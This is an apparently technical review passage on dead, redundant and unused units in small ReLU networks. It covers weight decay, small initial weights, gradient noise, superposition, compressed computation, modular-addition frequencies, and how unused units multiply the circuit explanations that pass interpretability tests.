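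Recent experiments on small networks are consistent with this. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks from large initial weights. Without weight decay, the network fitted the data quickly, but its units kept pointing in many directions. With weight decay of λ = 0.001, the training loss was low within a few hundred updates. Much later, all the live units had gathered into a few directions, with two dominant groups. The dead units stayed scattered while weight decay shrank their strengths to zero.

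*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which 1,000 hidden units learned nine data points over two million steps. The units ended in clusters no more than 0.045° across. But this run combined weight decay with very small initial weights, and small initial weights can align units on their own, so we can't tell which of the two caused the clustering.

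The amount of surplus also depends on when training stops. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) studied networks that memorize their training data long before they generalize. The share of inactive units fell quickly during memorization and then rose. It reached its low point earlier when weight decay was stronger.

### Small initial weights line units up

Units can also become copies without any weight decay, if their weights start out small enough. While every weight is tiny, the network outputs almost zero on every input, so the error on each example is simply its target. With half the squared error as the loss, unit i's incoming weights then move along

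aᵢ · Σ yₖxₖ, summed over the examples on which the unit fires.

The other units don't appear in this expression. Any two units that fire on the same examples and have outgoing weights of the same sign move in the same direction. They can turn a long way while they are still too small to affect the output.

In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018), Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly analysed this process for networks with one hidden layer trained by plain gradient descent, in the limit where the initial weights and the learning rate both go to zero. The units align with a limited set of directions before the loss changes significantly. For almost every starting point, the trained network then computes one of finitely many functions, which depend on the training data and not on the network's size. For K inputs on a line, each of these functions is piecewise linear with at most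 2K + 1 kinks. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units fitted five points, usually by joining them with straight lines. The same network produced a much more complicated curve when its initial weights were larger.

For XOR, only (0, 1) and (1, 0) contribute to the expression above, because the other inputs have targets of zero. If a unit has a positive outgoing weight and fires on both of these inputs, its incoming weights move towards a 1 : 1 ratio, with a bias twice as large as either weight. If it fires on only one, its rising bias soon makes it fire on the other too, and its weights and bias then move towards the same ratio. With zero initial biases and random signs, these two cases cover three units in eight, and all of those units end up doing the job of one, however many units the network has.

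That one unit can't compute XOR, because the network also needs a unit that responds to (1, 1) and lowers the output. This second unit has to come from the units that are still small. For example, a unit that fires only on (1, 1) and has a negative outgoing weight gets no gradient at first, since the target there is zero, but it starts growing once the aligned units have made the output at (1, 1) too high.

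Maennel and colleagues acknowledge that their idealization leaves too few units for this later stage. For example, if all the targets are positive and the inputs lie inside the unit ball, infinitesimal weights put every useful unit in the same direction, and the network can do no better than a single unit. With small but realistic weights, a few weak units still point in other directions and can grow later. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) shows that the problem can be permanent. According to *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), their result is that early alignment can stop a network from ever fitting its training data, even if it has far more units than it needs.

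Experiments show similar alignment when the weights are small but not infinitesimal. In a toy problem from *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), each of 50 hidden units either joined one of two groups or died, and the units in each group were well aligned. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the same pattern in networks with several layers. Early in training, many ReLU units in each layer have nonzero weights, but one unit per layer could typically produce the same output. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* also found two dominant groups after training from small weights without decay, although some weak units remained scattered.

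### Gradient noise and stochastic collapse

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, propose that the randomness of SGD also simplifies networks. They start from invariant sets, regions of parameter space that SGD can't leave once it is inside. For example, a unit whose activation function is zero at zero receives no further updates from the data if its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. Two units in a layer with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical.

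*Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) shows that the outgoing weights must match too. In the XOR network, h1 and h3 each have an outgoing weight of 0.5 and would remain copies however long training continued. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, they would drift apart as soon as the network made an error on an input where they fire.

Noise can draw training into a region that it then can't leave. The noise weakens as the network approaches the region, so each step multiplies the remaining distance by a random factor. Suppose this factor is 1.55 or 0.55 with equal probability. The distance then grows by 5% per step on average, but one step of each kind multiplies it by about 0.85, so in a typical run it shrinks towards zero. In continuous time, a distance with average growth rate μ and noise level ζ shrinks to zero whenever μ is less than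 ζ²/2. Training can therefore end up at a point that the full gradient pushes it away from. Chen, Kunin and colleagues demonstrate this on a one-parameter loss with a local maximum at zero, where simulated runs settle on the maximum once the noise is strong enough.

Their theorem for an actual hidden unit is much narrower. It covers one unit, w₂σ(w₁x), with a single number as input, squared error, and random noise of amplitude ζ added to the labels during training. The unit vanishes if

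σ′(0) · ηζ²/2 > |Σ xᵢyᵢ| / Σ xᵢ²,

where the right-hand side measures how strongly the data call for the unit. The activation function σ must be smooth, which excludes ReLU. This is much like the condition that removed the weak unit in the weight-decay example, with the noise term in place of λ. For linear networks with one hidden layer, they conjecture that noise has the same average effect as weight decay with λ = ηζ²/2.

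They looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, after replacing ReLU with GELU. They counted a unit as vanished if its weights were below 10% of the largest norm in its layer, and two units as identical if their weights differed by less than 10%. After training, some layers contained large clusters of nearly identical units. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units. A longer initial phase at a high learning rate also reduced the number of independent units, and it improved the final accuracy.

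These experiments don't isolate gradient noise, because every run used weight decay, and under SGD a higher learning rate also strengthens the decay applied at each step. Adding wrong labels at a fixed learning rate also reduced the number of independent units. This is better evidence, but wrong labels weaken the signal in the data as well as adding noise. Changing the batch size alters the noise without altering the decay per step, but those results were complicated and didn't follow the simple prediction.

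Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, extend the theory to give weight decay a larger role and argue that units merge in discrete blocks. Their condition for trapping implies that noise of equal strength in every direction can hold two units together on its own only if the units differ along a single direction. Otherwise, weight decay or the average gradient must also contribute. Real gradient noise, however, is not equal in every direction. They also observe weight decay driving mergers in networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay.

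*Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a result for a ReLU network with two hidden units and no biases. The network first learns a task that one unit could do, and weight decay shrinks the angle δ between the units exponentially during this phase. The network then switches to a task that needs the two units to point in different directions. Only inputs that activate exactly one of the units push them apart, and these make up a fraction δ/π of all inputs. At an angle of 0.001 radians, that is about one input in 3,100.

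Training on the full gradient separates the units after a delay proportional to the length of the first phase. SGD with small batches almost never draws the inputs needed to separate them, so the units stay together for a time that grows exponentially as the learning rate falls. The theorem requires a long first phase and a small learning rate, and its guarantee covers only about 1% of random starting points. Still, it gives an example of a network that has a redundant unit but no spare capacity, because its current task needs both units.

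### Frivolous units in wider networks

To measure how width affects units, Casper and colleagues multiplied the number of units (or filters, in convolutional layers) by factors from 1/4 to 4. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved as the networks got wider.

| Network | Data | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet photographs | 1/4x to 4x |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs | 1/4x to 1x, and up to 4x for one layer alone |
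| AlexNet and ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10, with correct or random labels | 1/4x to 4x |
| One hidden layer, 128 units at 1x | 1,000 synthetic examples with 10 or 10,000 inputs | 1/4x to 4x |

To measure prunability, they switched off random sets of units and recorded the share of test labels that didn't change. The number of prunable units is the number they could switch off before 20% of the labels changed, taking the best of three random selections. To measure redundancy, they used principal component analysis to find the combinations of units that account for most of the variation in each layer's activities. If 30 components explained 95% of the variance in a layer of 100 units, 70 units counted as redundant.

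Casper and colleagues summarize growth with a gain g, the factor by which a count rises when the width doubles. Suppose a layer of 100 units has 40 prunable ones. At g = 2, a layer of 200 would have 80. At g = 2.5, it would have 100, which raises the prunable share from 40% to 50%, but the number of other units would also rise, from 60 to 100. They calculate that untrained networks should have a gain of 2 on both measures.

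In trained networks, the gain was always above 2 except for redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet-56 with random labels. The numbers of non-prunable and non-redundant units also grew, but more slowly than the width. Networks that memorized random labels developed frivolous units too, so having many such units doesn't mean that a network has learned anything general.

Initialization had a large effect on the mix of prunable and redundant units. Among AlexNets that differed only in the variance of their initial weights, those with fewer prunable units had more redundant ones. In the small networks with 10,000 inputs, the smallest initial weights produced the most redundancy, as one would expect from the alignment account, but with ten inputs the initial variance made little difference.

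The results give less support to weight decay as a general explanation. AlexNets trained without explicit regularization also developed frivolous units, and adding weight decay, dropout or data augmentation changed the trends only modestly. Casper and colleagues found no visible effect of learning rate and batch size, but this doesn't test stochastic collapse, because they multiplied both by the same factor. The strength of gradient noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which stayed fixed.

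### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin's 2019 lottery-ticket hypothesis is another explanation of why wide networks work well. Under this hypothesis, a large network with random initial weights contains a sparse subnetwork, the winning ticket, that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone from the same initial weights. The usual way to find one is to train the network, remove the smallest weights, return the remaining weights to their initial values, and repeat. A wider network has more subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain a good one.

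In the XOR network, for example, using ten hidden units instead of two raises the probability of starting with at least two live ones from 9/16 to over 99.99%.

It isn't clear how much depends on the exact initial weights. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) reports that a ticket's connections and the signs of their weights may be enough to transfer its advantage to a network with different random weights. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cites a result that needs less luck: if a narrow network can express the target function, a typical larger network will generalize well.

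The lottery account explains why extra units are useful at the start, but not what happens to those outside the winning ticket. Casper and colleagues note this gap and ask why the losing subnetworks don't harm test performance. Weight decay, alignment and collapse are possible answers, so they are compatible with the lottery account. Winning tickets are also sets of individual connections rather than units, so a ticket can leave out most of a network's connections and still use every unit.

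### Unused units or shared work?

A network may survive random ablation because its output depends a little on each of many units, so the number of prunable units doesn't show how many are unused. In Casper and colleagues' calculation for untrained networks, each unit in a layer accounts, on average, for an equal share of the variation in the output, but removing a few units still leaves most labels unchanged.

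Casper and colleagues rely mainly on the gain, but sharing a signal across units can raise the gain too. In an idealized layer, every unit carries the same positive or negative signal plus independent noise, and the label is the sign of the total. Every unit makes the total slightly more accurate. Removing a fraction p of n units disturbs the average by an amount proportional to p/(n(1 − p)). If 50 of 100 units can be removed before too many labels change, then 133 of 200 can be removed, which is a gain of 2.7 even though every unit is in use.

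The redundancy measure has a similar weakness. If the noise variance in each unit is 4% of the signal variance, one component explains 96% of the variance in a layer of 100 units, and 99 units count as redundant. But averaging all 100 units cuts the noise variance to a hundredth of that in a single unit.

The AlexNet results rule out the simplest form of this objection, that the units share a common signal. If they did, prunability and redundancy should increase together, but changing the initialization raised one and lowered the other. Units with unrelated activities could still share a computation, and random ablation can't distinguish that from disuse.

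Methods that don't rely on random ablation give stronger evidence that wide networks contain unused units. Chen, Kunin and colleagues identified vanished and nearly identical units directly from their weights, and *Maxwell's Demon at Work* reports that removing units that were silent on the training data caused almost no loss of accuracy. Neither study examined the networks that Casper and colleagues trained, so we still don't know what fraction of the frivolous units in those networks were really unused.

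## Groups of features that a small network leaves out

In a network with fewer hidden units than input features, some features may have no effect on the output even when every unit is live. These features form dead feature groups, and the training loss does not reliably show whether a network has any.

### More features than hidden units

The standard model of this situation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network squeezes n features into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the features:

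h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden units here have no activation function, and the ReLU acts only on the outputs. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W holds the weights from feature i to the hidden units. If that column is zero, feature i never reaches the hidden layer, and the network's output for it is the same on every input.

Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The loss is a weighted squared error, added up over the inputs and features:

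L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 hidden units, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always learned the five most important features. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active, so the other fifteen had no effect on the output. The top five features account for 83% of the total importance, so a network that reconstructs them perfectly and outputs the average value for the rest has 83% less loss than one that outputs averages for all 20, even though it leaves out three quarters of the features.

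As the features became sparser, the ReLU network represented more of them than it had hidden units, by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It causes interference, because an active feature partly activates the outputs of others. Sparse features are rarely active together, and the ReLU removes negative interference, so the benefit of representing more features can outweigh the interference.

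The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit, and it shows when a feature gets zero weight. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The network could use W = [1, 0], which leaves out the second feature, or W = [1, −1], which stores the two in opposite directions. With the best constant output for the missing feature, and no biases in the second network, the expected losses are:

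- leaving out feature 2: I₂(p/3 − p²/4)
- storing both: (I₁ + I₂)p²/6

The first expression is feature 2's variance multiplied by its importance. The second network makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each output is then off by the smaller of the two feature values, and the square of that smaller value averages 1/6.

If I₁ = 1 and I₂ is no larger, leaving out feature 2 gives a lower loss whenever I₂ < 2p/(4 − 5p). At p = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.06, so the network should drop feature 2 only if it is very unimportant. At p = 0.5 the threshold is 0.67, and above p = 4/7 the network should drop feature 2 even if both features are equally important. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between these arrangements, as their own theoretical comparison predicts.

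Making every feature rarer helps a network represent more of them, but it may leave out a feature that is rare while the others are common. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with two hidden dimensions represented five equally sparse features as a regular pentagon. When they made one feature much rarer than the others, its weights went to zero and the remaining four formed two opposite pairs.

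### Fifty units and a hundred functions

Elhage and colleagues' network only has to store and reconstruct its features. Computing a separate nonlinear function of each feature is harder. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU units on 100 features. Each feature was active with probability 0.01, and its value when active was drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. The target for each feature was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A residual connection supplied the xᵢ term, so the 50 units had to compute only the 100 ReLU functions.

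The trained network had a lower loss than the obvious solution, which gives one unit to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The network treated all 100 features about equally. When a feature had the value 1, the network's output for it was about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues described the network as computing more functions than it had units. They called this "compressed computation" because they couldn't establish whether it was the same as computation in superposition. They also used the network to test a method that splits weights into components, and the method found a component for each of the 100 features.

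Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the residual connection had changed the task. A fixed random matrix spread the 100 features over 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose read them back out. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular but not exactly so, and each feature therefore leaked into the outputs for the others, typically by about 3% of its value. The units could lower the loss by cancelling these leaks, so their real target was

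ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the leaks with their signs reversed.

Several experiments pointed to M as the source of the network's advantage. Networks trained on sparse inputs without M did no better than the baseline. Bhagat and colleagues also trained a network with M and then continued training without it. The loss immediately returned to the baseline, so the solution learned with M still depended on it. When they replaced M with random matrices, the loss fell as the standard deviation of the entries increased to about 0.03, then rose.

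Without M, the network can't do better than handling half the features perfectly and ignoring the rest, at least when a single feature is active. Suppose that feature is positive. The simplified network has no biases, so its outputs are the feature's value times a fixed column of 100 numbers. The ideal column has a 1 in the feature's own place and zeros elsewhere. Together, the 100 ideal columns form the identity matrix, but the network's columns form a matrix of rank 50 at most, because everything passes through 50 units. By the Eckart–Young theorem in linear algebra, such a matrix differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50, which is exactly the error from handling only half the features.

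With M, the columns to match are those of I + M. The mixing makes some directions in this matrix stronger and others weaker, so a rank-50 matrix can get closer to it by covering the strong ones. Bhagat and colleagues also found that the trained units mostly read from and wrote to the 50 leading directions of I + M, which fits this explanation. Their "probably" is fair, though, because the explanation is incomplete: M also adds targets on negative inputs. The network they built by hand from M alone beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network.

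### What it costs to ignore a feature

The baseline loss comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a feature is active with probability p and uniform on [−1, 1], and the network always outputs zero for it. The expected squared error is

p × ½ ∫₋₁¹ ReLU(x)² dx = p × ½ × ⅓ = p/6

The factor of ½ appears because half of the active values are negative, and zero is the correct output for those. With half of the features ignored, the average loss over all features is p/12. If the features ranged over [0, 1] instead, the loss for each ignored feature would be p/3.

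At p = 0.01, a network that outputs zero for everything has an average squared error of 0.0017, and one that ignores half its features has 0.0008. These errors are misleadingly small because the right answer is nearly always zero. Bhagat and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the loss by p, which gives 0.167 for an ignored feature and 0.083 for the baseline that ignores half the features.

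But dividing by p doesn't show how the error is distributed. With two features and one unit, the unit can be dedicated to one feature or shared by both. A dedicated unit computes ReLU(x₁) and doesn't use x₂. A shared unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and sends half of the result to each output. The table gives the errors when one feature is 1 and the other is 0.

| Unit | Errors when x₁ = 1 | Errors when x₂ = 1 | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
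|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The total squared error is the same in both cases, but it falls entirely on the second output with the dedicated unit and is split evenly with the shared unit. The average loss therefore doesn't show whether the network lacks a feature. Measuring the loss separately for each feature does, since the losses are 0 and 1 with the dedicated unit and 0.5 and 0.5 with the shared unit.

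The table also shows that the shared unit is four times better under a fourth-power loss, because that loss penalizes one large error much more than several small ones.

### The follow-up with fourth-power error

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tried this on the full problem. They removed the residual connection, so that M was zero, and trained 50 ReLU units on 100 features with p = 0.02. (Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers in this dispute, so it is partly a case of researchers correcting their own work.)

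To measure how evenly the error was spread, they divided the standard deviation of the per-feature errors by their mean. This ratio is 0 if every feature has the same error, and 1 if half the features have no error and the other half share the same positive one. Under squared error the ratio was 0.999. The network handled 50 features and left out 50, almost exactly as in the baseline. Under fourth-power error it handled all 100 about equally, with a ratio of about 0.03. The other exponents they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave similar results.

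The fourth-power network assigns each feature a code of 5 to 7 units, and each unit serves 10 to 12 features. Two features may share a unit, but their codes overlap little, so the output layer can usually separate them. To check that the choice of units identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity that one feature produced onto the units of another feature with a code of the same length. The second feature's output was then always the largest.

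This sharing causes leakage, which the network reduces by undershooting, with an average slope of 0.81 where the true ReLU has a slope of 1. The published per-feature errors omit most of the leakage because they count only samples where that feature is positive. On those samples an ignored feature has an error of 1/3, and the fourth-power network does far better than that on every feature. But the rank argument applies to this network too, so with a slope of 0.81, its total squared error on inputs with one active feature must be at least 38% higher than the baseline's. The network "handles all 100" features in the sense that it responds properly to each, but it isn't more accurate by the measure that the original network was trained on.

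Squared error leads to sharing in Elhage and colleagues' model but not here, probably because of the position of the ReLU. In their model it comes last, where it can cut off interference before the output. In compressed computation it comes before the output weights, so interference goes straight into the output. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) rightly doesn't take this comparison to show that representation and computation always need different training pressures. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts that the fourth-power network computes in superposition, which seems right, but the evidence from larger networks is thinner. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained 500 units on 1,000 features and got a ratio of 0.06, but they checked only how the error was spread, not the mechanism.

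### Missing frequencies in modular addition

A network can also leave out features without getting any answer wrong. In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. XOR is modular addition with n = 2.

Trained networks usually solve this task with waves. A typical unit's incoming weight from a follows a cosine that completes f cycles as a runs through its n values, and its weight from b does the same. The number f is the unit's frequency. There are ⌊n/2⌋ different frequencies (n/2, rounded down), which makes 29 for n = 59. Units with the same frequency form a cluster in which different units have their peaks at different places. Together, a cluster gives each candidate answer k a score proportional to

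cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

which is highest at the correct answer.

One cluster is enough in principle when n is prime, but the margin is tiny. With n = 59 and f = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.994, against 1 for the correct answer. Adding a second cluster with f = 20 lowers that wrong answer's score to 0.46 out of 2, but an answer off by three still scores 1.94. A third cluster with f = 10 lowers the score of the answer off by three to 0.95 out of 3, but an answer off by six scores 2.77, so a fourth frequency would help.

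How many frequencies do networks learn? McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight in one-layer transformers, the type of network used in language models. They estimate how many should be enough. If the frequencies are random, then with probability ρ every wrong answer scores at least δm below the correct one, provided that the number of frequencies m satisfies

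m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ ≈ 0.16 and ρ = ½, this reduces to m > ln n, or m > 4.1 for n = 59. A margin of δ = 0.5 raises the bound to 9.7. The formula therefore predicts how the count grows with n better than it predicts the exact count, and its derivation uses an approximation to the cosine that McCracken and colleagues admit is poor in places. In their experiments, with n as high as 4,999, the number of learned frequencies rose roughly in proportion to log n, as predicted, so the share of frequencies that a network leaves out grows with n.

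The exception is networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, which learn all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies. (In a one-hot encoding, each possible value of a and b has its own input, which is 1 for that value and 0 otherwise.) Earlier theoretical work had shown that using all the frequencies gives the largest possible margin. McCracken and colleagues trained such networks with 1,024 hidden units for n from 59 to 66. They found that adding a second hidden layer, or a trainable layer that re-encodes the inputs, reduced the number of frequencies to a few, but they don't know why.

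Nobody has a good theory of how many units a frequency needs. If 1,024 units were divided evenly among 29 frequencies, each cluster would have about 35 units. With five frequencies, each would have about 205. A network can therefore lack most of the available features and still have, on average, about 200 units for each one it uses.

The missing frequencies are dead feature groups, but leaving one out only narrows the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones, so an accuracy test can't detect it. In the compressed-computation network, by contrast, ignoring a feature makes the output for that feature wrong.

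### Units that don't fit a frequency

Most first-layer units in McCracken and colleagues' networks fit a single wave well. Narrower networks had more units with a noticeable second frequency. In networks much wider than the task requires, a few units followed a wave with a half-integer frequency, such as 3.5 cycles, which earlier theoretical models don't allow. Units in later layers of transformers often mix several waves. Some networks still got every answer right after the researchers replaced every unit with its fitted waves, so those networks didn't need the irregularities to answer correctly.

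The good fit applies to a selected set of units. In their study of width, with n = 59 and between 512 and 16,392 units, McCracken and colleagues kept only networks with essentially perfect accuracy. They then deleted every unit whose weighted sum never reached 0.01 on any input, calling these units dead. This is sensible if the aim is to describe the units that contribute to the output, but someone who reverse-engineers the whole network will also find units with no clear frequency and almost no effect.

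### Modular addition without frequencies

Nothing about the task forces a network to use waves at all. Three ReLU units can do it for any n:

- h1 = ReLU(a + b)
- h2 = ReLU(a + b − n + 1)
- h3 = ReLU(a + b − n)

answer = h1 − n·h2 + n·h3

If a + b is less than n, then h2 and h3 are zero and the answer is the sum. Otherwise h2 is larger than h3 by 1, which subtracts n from the sum. For example, with n = 59, a = 40 and b = 30, the units give 70, 12 and 11, and the answer is 70 − 708 + 649 = 11. For n = 2, h3 is zero on all four inputs, which leaves the two-unit XOR network.

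The same three units work with one-hot inputs and a separate output for each candidate answer. The incoming weights from the n possible values of a are then 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1, and likewise for b. Candidate k gets the score 2k × answer − k², which is highest when k is the correct answer.

This construction depends on ReLU being exactly zero for negative inputs. With GELU and the same weights, h3 is about −0.16 when a + b = 58, and multiplying it by 59 moves the answer from 58 to about 49. As in the XOR network, a test set that is too small can also make needed units look dead. For n = 59, h2 and h3 both output zero on the 1,770 of 3,481 pairs whose sum is below 59.

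Fourier analysis alone would be misleading for this network, because it would find all 29 frequencies even though the network has no frequency clusters. The incoming weights form a straight ramp, which contains some of every frequency, with the most at f = 1.

Training probably wouldn't find this solution, because some of its output weights are close to 7,000 for n = 59, and weight decay would penalize them heavily. The example shows that the task doesn't require clusters of waves, even though training tends to produce them. Correct answers on every input are therefore no evidence that a network has these clusters.

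### Do different seeds learn the same features?

Researchers often train a network several times from different random seeds to check whether the runs learned the same features. The answer depends on why features are missing.

In the squared-error version of compressed computation, all 100 features are equally common and important, so the data don't favor any particular half. If two networks trained from different seeds each handled a random 50 features, they would share about 25, and about 25 others would be missing from both. Their losses could still be identical. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the evenness ratio varied by at most 0.003 between seeds, but this doesn't show that the networks handled the same features.

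If two networks for n = 59 each picked five of the 29 frequencies at random, they would share fewer than one on average, and 36% of such pairs would share none. McCracken and colleagues nevertheless argue that networks for modular addition are alike at a more abstract level. Each cluster narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network combines several clusters to single out one. Two networks can both follow this scheme without sharing a frequency. The claim is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that the networks contain the same features.

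Networks trained from different seeds can also agree because of the data. In Elhage and colleagues' model with unequal importance and dense features, every well-trained network keeps the same few most important features. For n = 66, McCracken and colleagues found that networks learn frequencies that share a factor with 66 more often than other frequencies, so networks from two seeds will overlap more often than by chance. One-layer networks with one-hot inputs use every frequency, so they agree completely. To show that two networks learned the same features, researchers therefore need to list the features each one uses and compare the overlap with what chance and the data would produce anyway.

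## How unused units multiply the explanations that pass a test

A single network usually has many explanations that pass the same test. Unused units account for some of them, because including these units in a circuit may not change its output. Explanations may also differ between networks trained from different seeds, because those networks can use different features.

### Counting the ways to include a dead unit

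Suppose a circuit can be any subgraph in which each hidden unit has at least one incoming and one outgoing connection. Running the circuit alone means cutting every connection outside it but keeping the biases of the output and the circuit's hidden units.

A dead unit sends zero along every outgoing connection, so including it doesn't change the circuit's output. If it has p incoming and q outgoing connections, there are 2^p − 1 ways to choose at least one incoming connection and 2^q − 1 ways to choose at least one outgoing connection. A circuit can also leave the unit out, so the number of options is

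1 + (2^p − 1)(2^q − 1)

This number grows quickly with width. In a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of k units and one output, a dead unit in the first hidden layer has p = 2 and q = k. That gives 22 options for k = 3 and 94 for k = 5. (The formula assumes that the circuit includes all the units at the other ends of these connections.)

The formula also assumes that the unit stays dead when a circuit cuts some of its incoming connections. A first-layer unit in an XOR network always does, because cutting a connection from an input has the same effect on the unit as setting that input to 0, and the four test inputs already cover every such case. In a deeper layer, cutting a connection can revive the unit. Suppose a second-layer unit computes ReLU(h2 − h1), where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) as before. The unit is dead because h2 − h1 is never above zero on the four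 inputs. If a circuit cuts the connection from h1, the unit computes ReLU(h2) and fires at (1, 1).

### Forty-eight circuits for one mechanism

In the six-unit XOR network, each hidden unit has two incoming connections and one outgoing connection, if connections with zero weight count. There are therefore four options for each unit and 4^6 = 4,096 candidate circuits. If a circuit must reproduce the network's four outputs exactly, the options that pass are:

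- h4 (dead): all 4, since it outputs zero however the circuit connects it.
- h5 (unread): all 4, since its outgoing weight is zero.
- h6 (constant): 3, since leaving it out would lower every output by 0.7. Its incoming weights are zero, so any nonempty set of incoming connections will do.
- h1, h2 and h3: 1 each. Cutting any incoming connection to h1 or h3 makes the output too low at (0, 1) or (1, 0), and cutting one to h2 makes it too high at (1, 1).

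This makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 perfect circuits, all of which compute XOR by adding the inputs and subtracting 2 when both are on.

A minimality rule, which counts a circuit only if no smaller circuit inside it passes, removes most of these. h4 and h5 drop out, and h6 keeps a single incoming connection. The two remaining circuits differ only in whether h6's zero-weight connection comes from x1 or x2. It works better to treat two circuits as the same if each unit contributes the same amount to the output in both on every test input, which reduces all 48 to one.

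The test also affects the count. Suppose again that only the label matters and that any output above 0.4 counts as a 1. Each input can now reach the output through h1, h3 or both, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements instead of one, and 432 perfect circuits. Minimality reduces this to eight, and merging reduces it to four. In two of these four, one unit adds the inputs. In the other two, h1 detects one input and h3 detects the other, which looks like a different algorithm. But the two-unit XOR network has only one perfect circuit under either test, so every extra circuit here comes from the four units the network does not need.

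### Exhaustive counts in trained networks

Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for explanations of small trained networks and counted them. The networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of k units and one output for each logic gate they learned, such as AND, OR, XOR or implication. Training used inputs of 0 and 1, usually with random noise added, and continued until the mean squared error was below 0.001 per gate.

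They used two search strategies. The first starts with the "where" by running each possible circuit alone and keeping those with perfect accuracy. It then interprets each one by choosing a cutoff for each unit that divides its activities into 0s and 1s, and finding a logic gate that matches the result. A circuit can have many interpretations, because a unit may allow several cutoffs or gates.

The second strategy starts with the "what", a logical formula for the task, and looks for units that could hold the formula's intermediate values. To test a candidate mapping between values and units, the experimenter records those units' activities on one input and inserts them while the network processes another. The experimenter then swaps the corresponding intermediate value in the formula. A mapping is perfect if the network and the formula give the same answer after these swaps for every pair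 of inputs.

In an XOR network with k = 3, the first strategy found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second tested only two formulas but still found 159 perfect minimal mappings (those that pass the paper's rule against trivial variants).

These totals overstate the ambiguity. For example, a second XOR network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. Four of the 56 formulas tried had valid mappings, 12 in total. But all four formulas combine the same two intermediate results, "A or B" and "A and B", and differ only in negations and repetition. In every mapping, two of the three first-layer units are interchangeable, and so are two second-layer units wherever the formula uses them. If interchangeable units are counted as one, each formula has only one mapping. This doesn't prove that the units are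 strictly redundant, since two units can divide the inputs in the same way without having proportional activities.

Some interpretations differ only for combinations of unit values that never occur. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in this network. In one, the output is the negation of one second-layer unit and ignores the other. In another, the output also requires the second unit to be 1. The two gates give different outputs only when both units are 0, which doesn't happen on any of the four inputs. Extra interpretations of this kind can appear even when every unit is live.

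### Wider networks and more tasks

As k rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. The medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation.

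Part of the increase comes from the larger number of candidates. A network with k = 2 has 10 connections, which gives about a thousand possible sets of connections. With k = 5 it has 40 connections and about a trillion possible sets.

Méloux and colleagues also trained networks with k = 3 on up to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four, and showed no statistically significant change after that. They had expected more tasks to make a network use its units more efficiently. Having fewer spare units would explain the decline, but they didn't count unused units, and sharing units between tasks might also restrict which explanations fit.

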